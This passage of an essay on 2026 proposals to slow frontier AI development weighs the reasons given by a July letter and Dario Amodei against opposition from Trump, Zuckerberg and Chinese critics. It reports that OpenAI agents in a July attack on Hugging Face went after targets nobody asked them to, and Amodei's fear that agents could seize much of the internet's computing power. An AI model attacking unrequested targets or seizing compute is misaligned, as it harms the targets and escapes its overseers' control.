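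The signatories were concerned mainly about speed. According to Notebookcheck, they wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which human working speed would no longer limit progress. They wanted to be able to gain time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The obstacle, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that any company that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage.

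Amodei went further in September and called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had begun to speed up AI research and could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Second, in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

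He also named cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks of AI, and wrote that a commercial race could make them worse. Sorting the reasons given in July and September shows how many would survive free alignment:

| Reason for slowing down | Who gives it | What remains if alignment is free |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Letter, Amodei | Too little time to govern, but not loss of control to disobedient systems |
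| AI agents attack targets without being told to | Amodei | Nothing |
| Criminals use AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism | Amodei | All of it |
| AI disrupts the economy | Amodei | Most of it |
| The public needs time to deliberate | Amodei | All of it |
| Companies and governments need better security and oversight | Letter | The part directed at thieves, misuse and abuse of power |

Most of the reasons remain at least in part, but they aren't equally important. Misalignment is central to both of the developments that convinced Amodei, and he would use most of the time gained to work on it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the main uses of that time as better alignment, research into what happens inside models, more careful operations and more testing. Amodei also cites public deliberation as a benefit.

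Amodei's view of earlier proposals also suggests that he values extra time mainly for alignment work. He writes that pausing AI in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. That is a good objection to a pause for alignment research but a poor one to a pause for governing, because legislators could have used extra time in 2023 as well as in 2026. If alignment had been free, his case for slowing down in 2026 would have been weaker, but the case for having started earlier would have been stronger than he allows.

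### Does Amodei's plan avoid the conflicts?

Amodei proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support to do this because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express reports that he describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

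The evaluators would still be useful if alignment were free, because they could check whether a company's limits on misuse worked and whether it had given its models secret instructions. An agreement between companies is riskier, because it makes them act more like a single project. Companies that are allowed to agree on how fast to improve their models might also find it easier to agree on prices or on which customers to refuse.

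A greater tension is that Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities while keeping the American lead over China. If American companies alone slowed down by that much, a seven-month lead would become a lag of 5 to 17 months. He therefore also supports limits on chip exports, stronger protection against theft and measures to stop rivals from training models on the outputs of American ones. These measures might preserve the lead, but the United States would then be asking China to cooperate while showing that it intends to stay ahead.

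The New Indian Express discusses a model of a two-player race. In one possible outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the lagging state speeds up to overtake it. In the model, the lagging state stops doing this if it becomes more afraid of losing control over AI, but not if it has fewer chips. Free alignment would remove that fear, so slowing down would depend on the lagging state's fear of war, misuse or disruption at home.

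### Opposition, and what followed

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's proposal, and that Altman promised OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. President Trump rejected the proposal. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Rendall and colleagues also quote him as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

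Trump's slogan implies that the winner gets everything. If he is right, neither side should be willing to risk coming second, and agreements will be hard to enforce. But saying so may also persuade China that it must not lose. Alberto thinks the United States could slow down without losing its dominance, because two American companies are at the frontier and China is too far behind. That is plausible for a slowdown of a few months, but not for the year or two that Amodei wants, unless China slows down too.

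Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also stressed competition in an August essay, a month before Amodei's. According to Rendall and colleagues, he wrote of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". His chief scientist had signed the July letter weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want the ability to slow down and still prefer not to use it, but Zuckerberg emphasizes keeping the lead.

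Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. The export controls meant to make a slowdown safe for the United States thus gave Chinese critics a reason to dismiss it.

Critics at home objected that the proposal came from Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that companies racing for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the industry police itself. A common speed limit can protect whichever company is leading when it takes effect. If alignment were free, a leading company would find it harder to answer the suspicion that it wanted a limit to protect its lead, because it could no longer say that slowing down kept its systems under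 control. A legislature that set the limit for public reasons, such as time to prepare hospitals for a pandemic, could answer that suspicion better.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators can report how fast a company is moving, but they don't slow it down. Amodei therefore proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

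In the same essay, Amodei discussed Anthropic's attempt to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be responsible. He thinks this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, but admits, despite his strong interest in denying it, that being ahead also accelerates the field. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same argument about states.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied in December that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are woefully inadequate. With free alignment, the second complaint would lose much of its force, but the first would not. thezvi also grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, except for their economic and social impacts. Those impacts depend on how fast companies and governments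 put AI to use, so a law that limited only how fast AI could improve itself would do little about the systems they already have.
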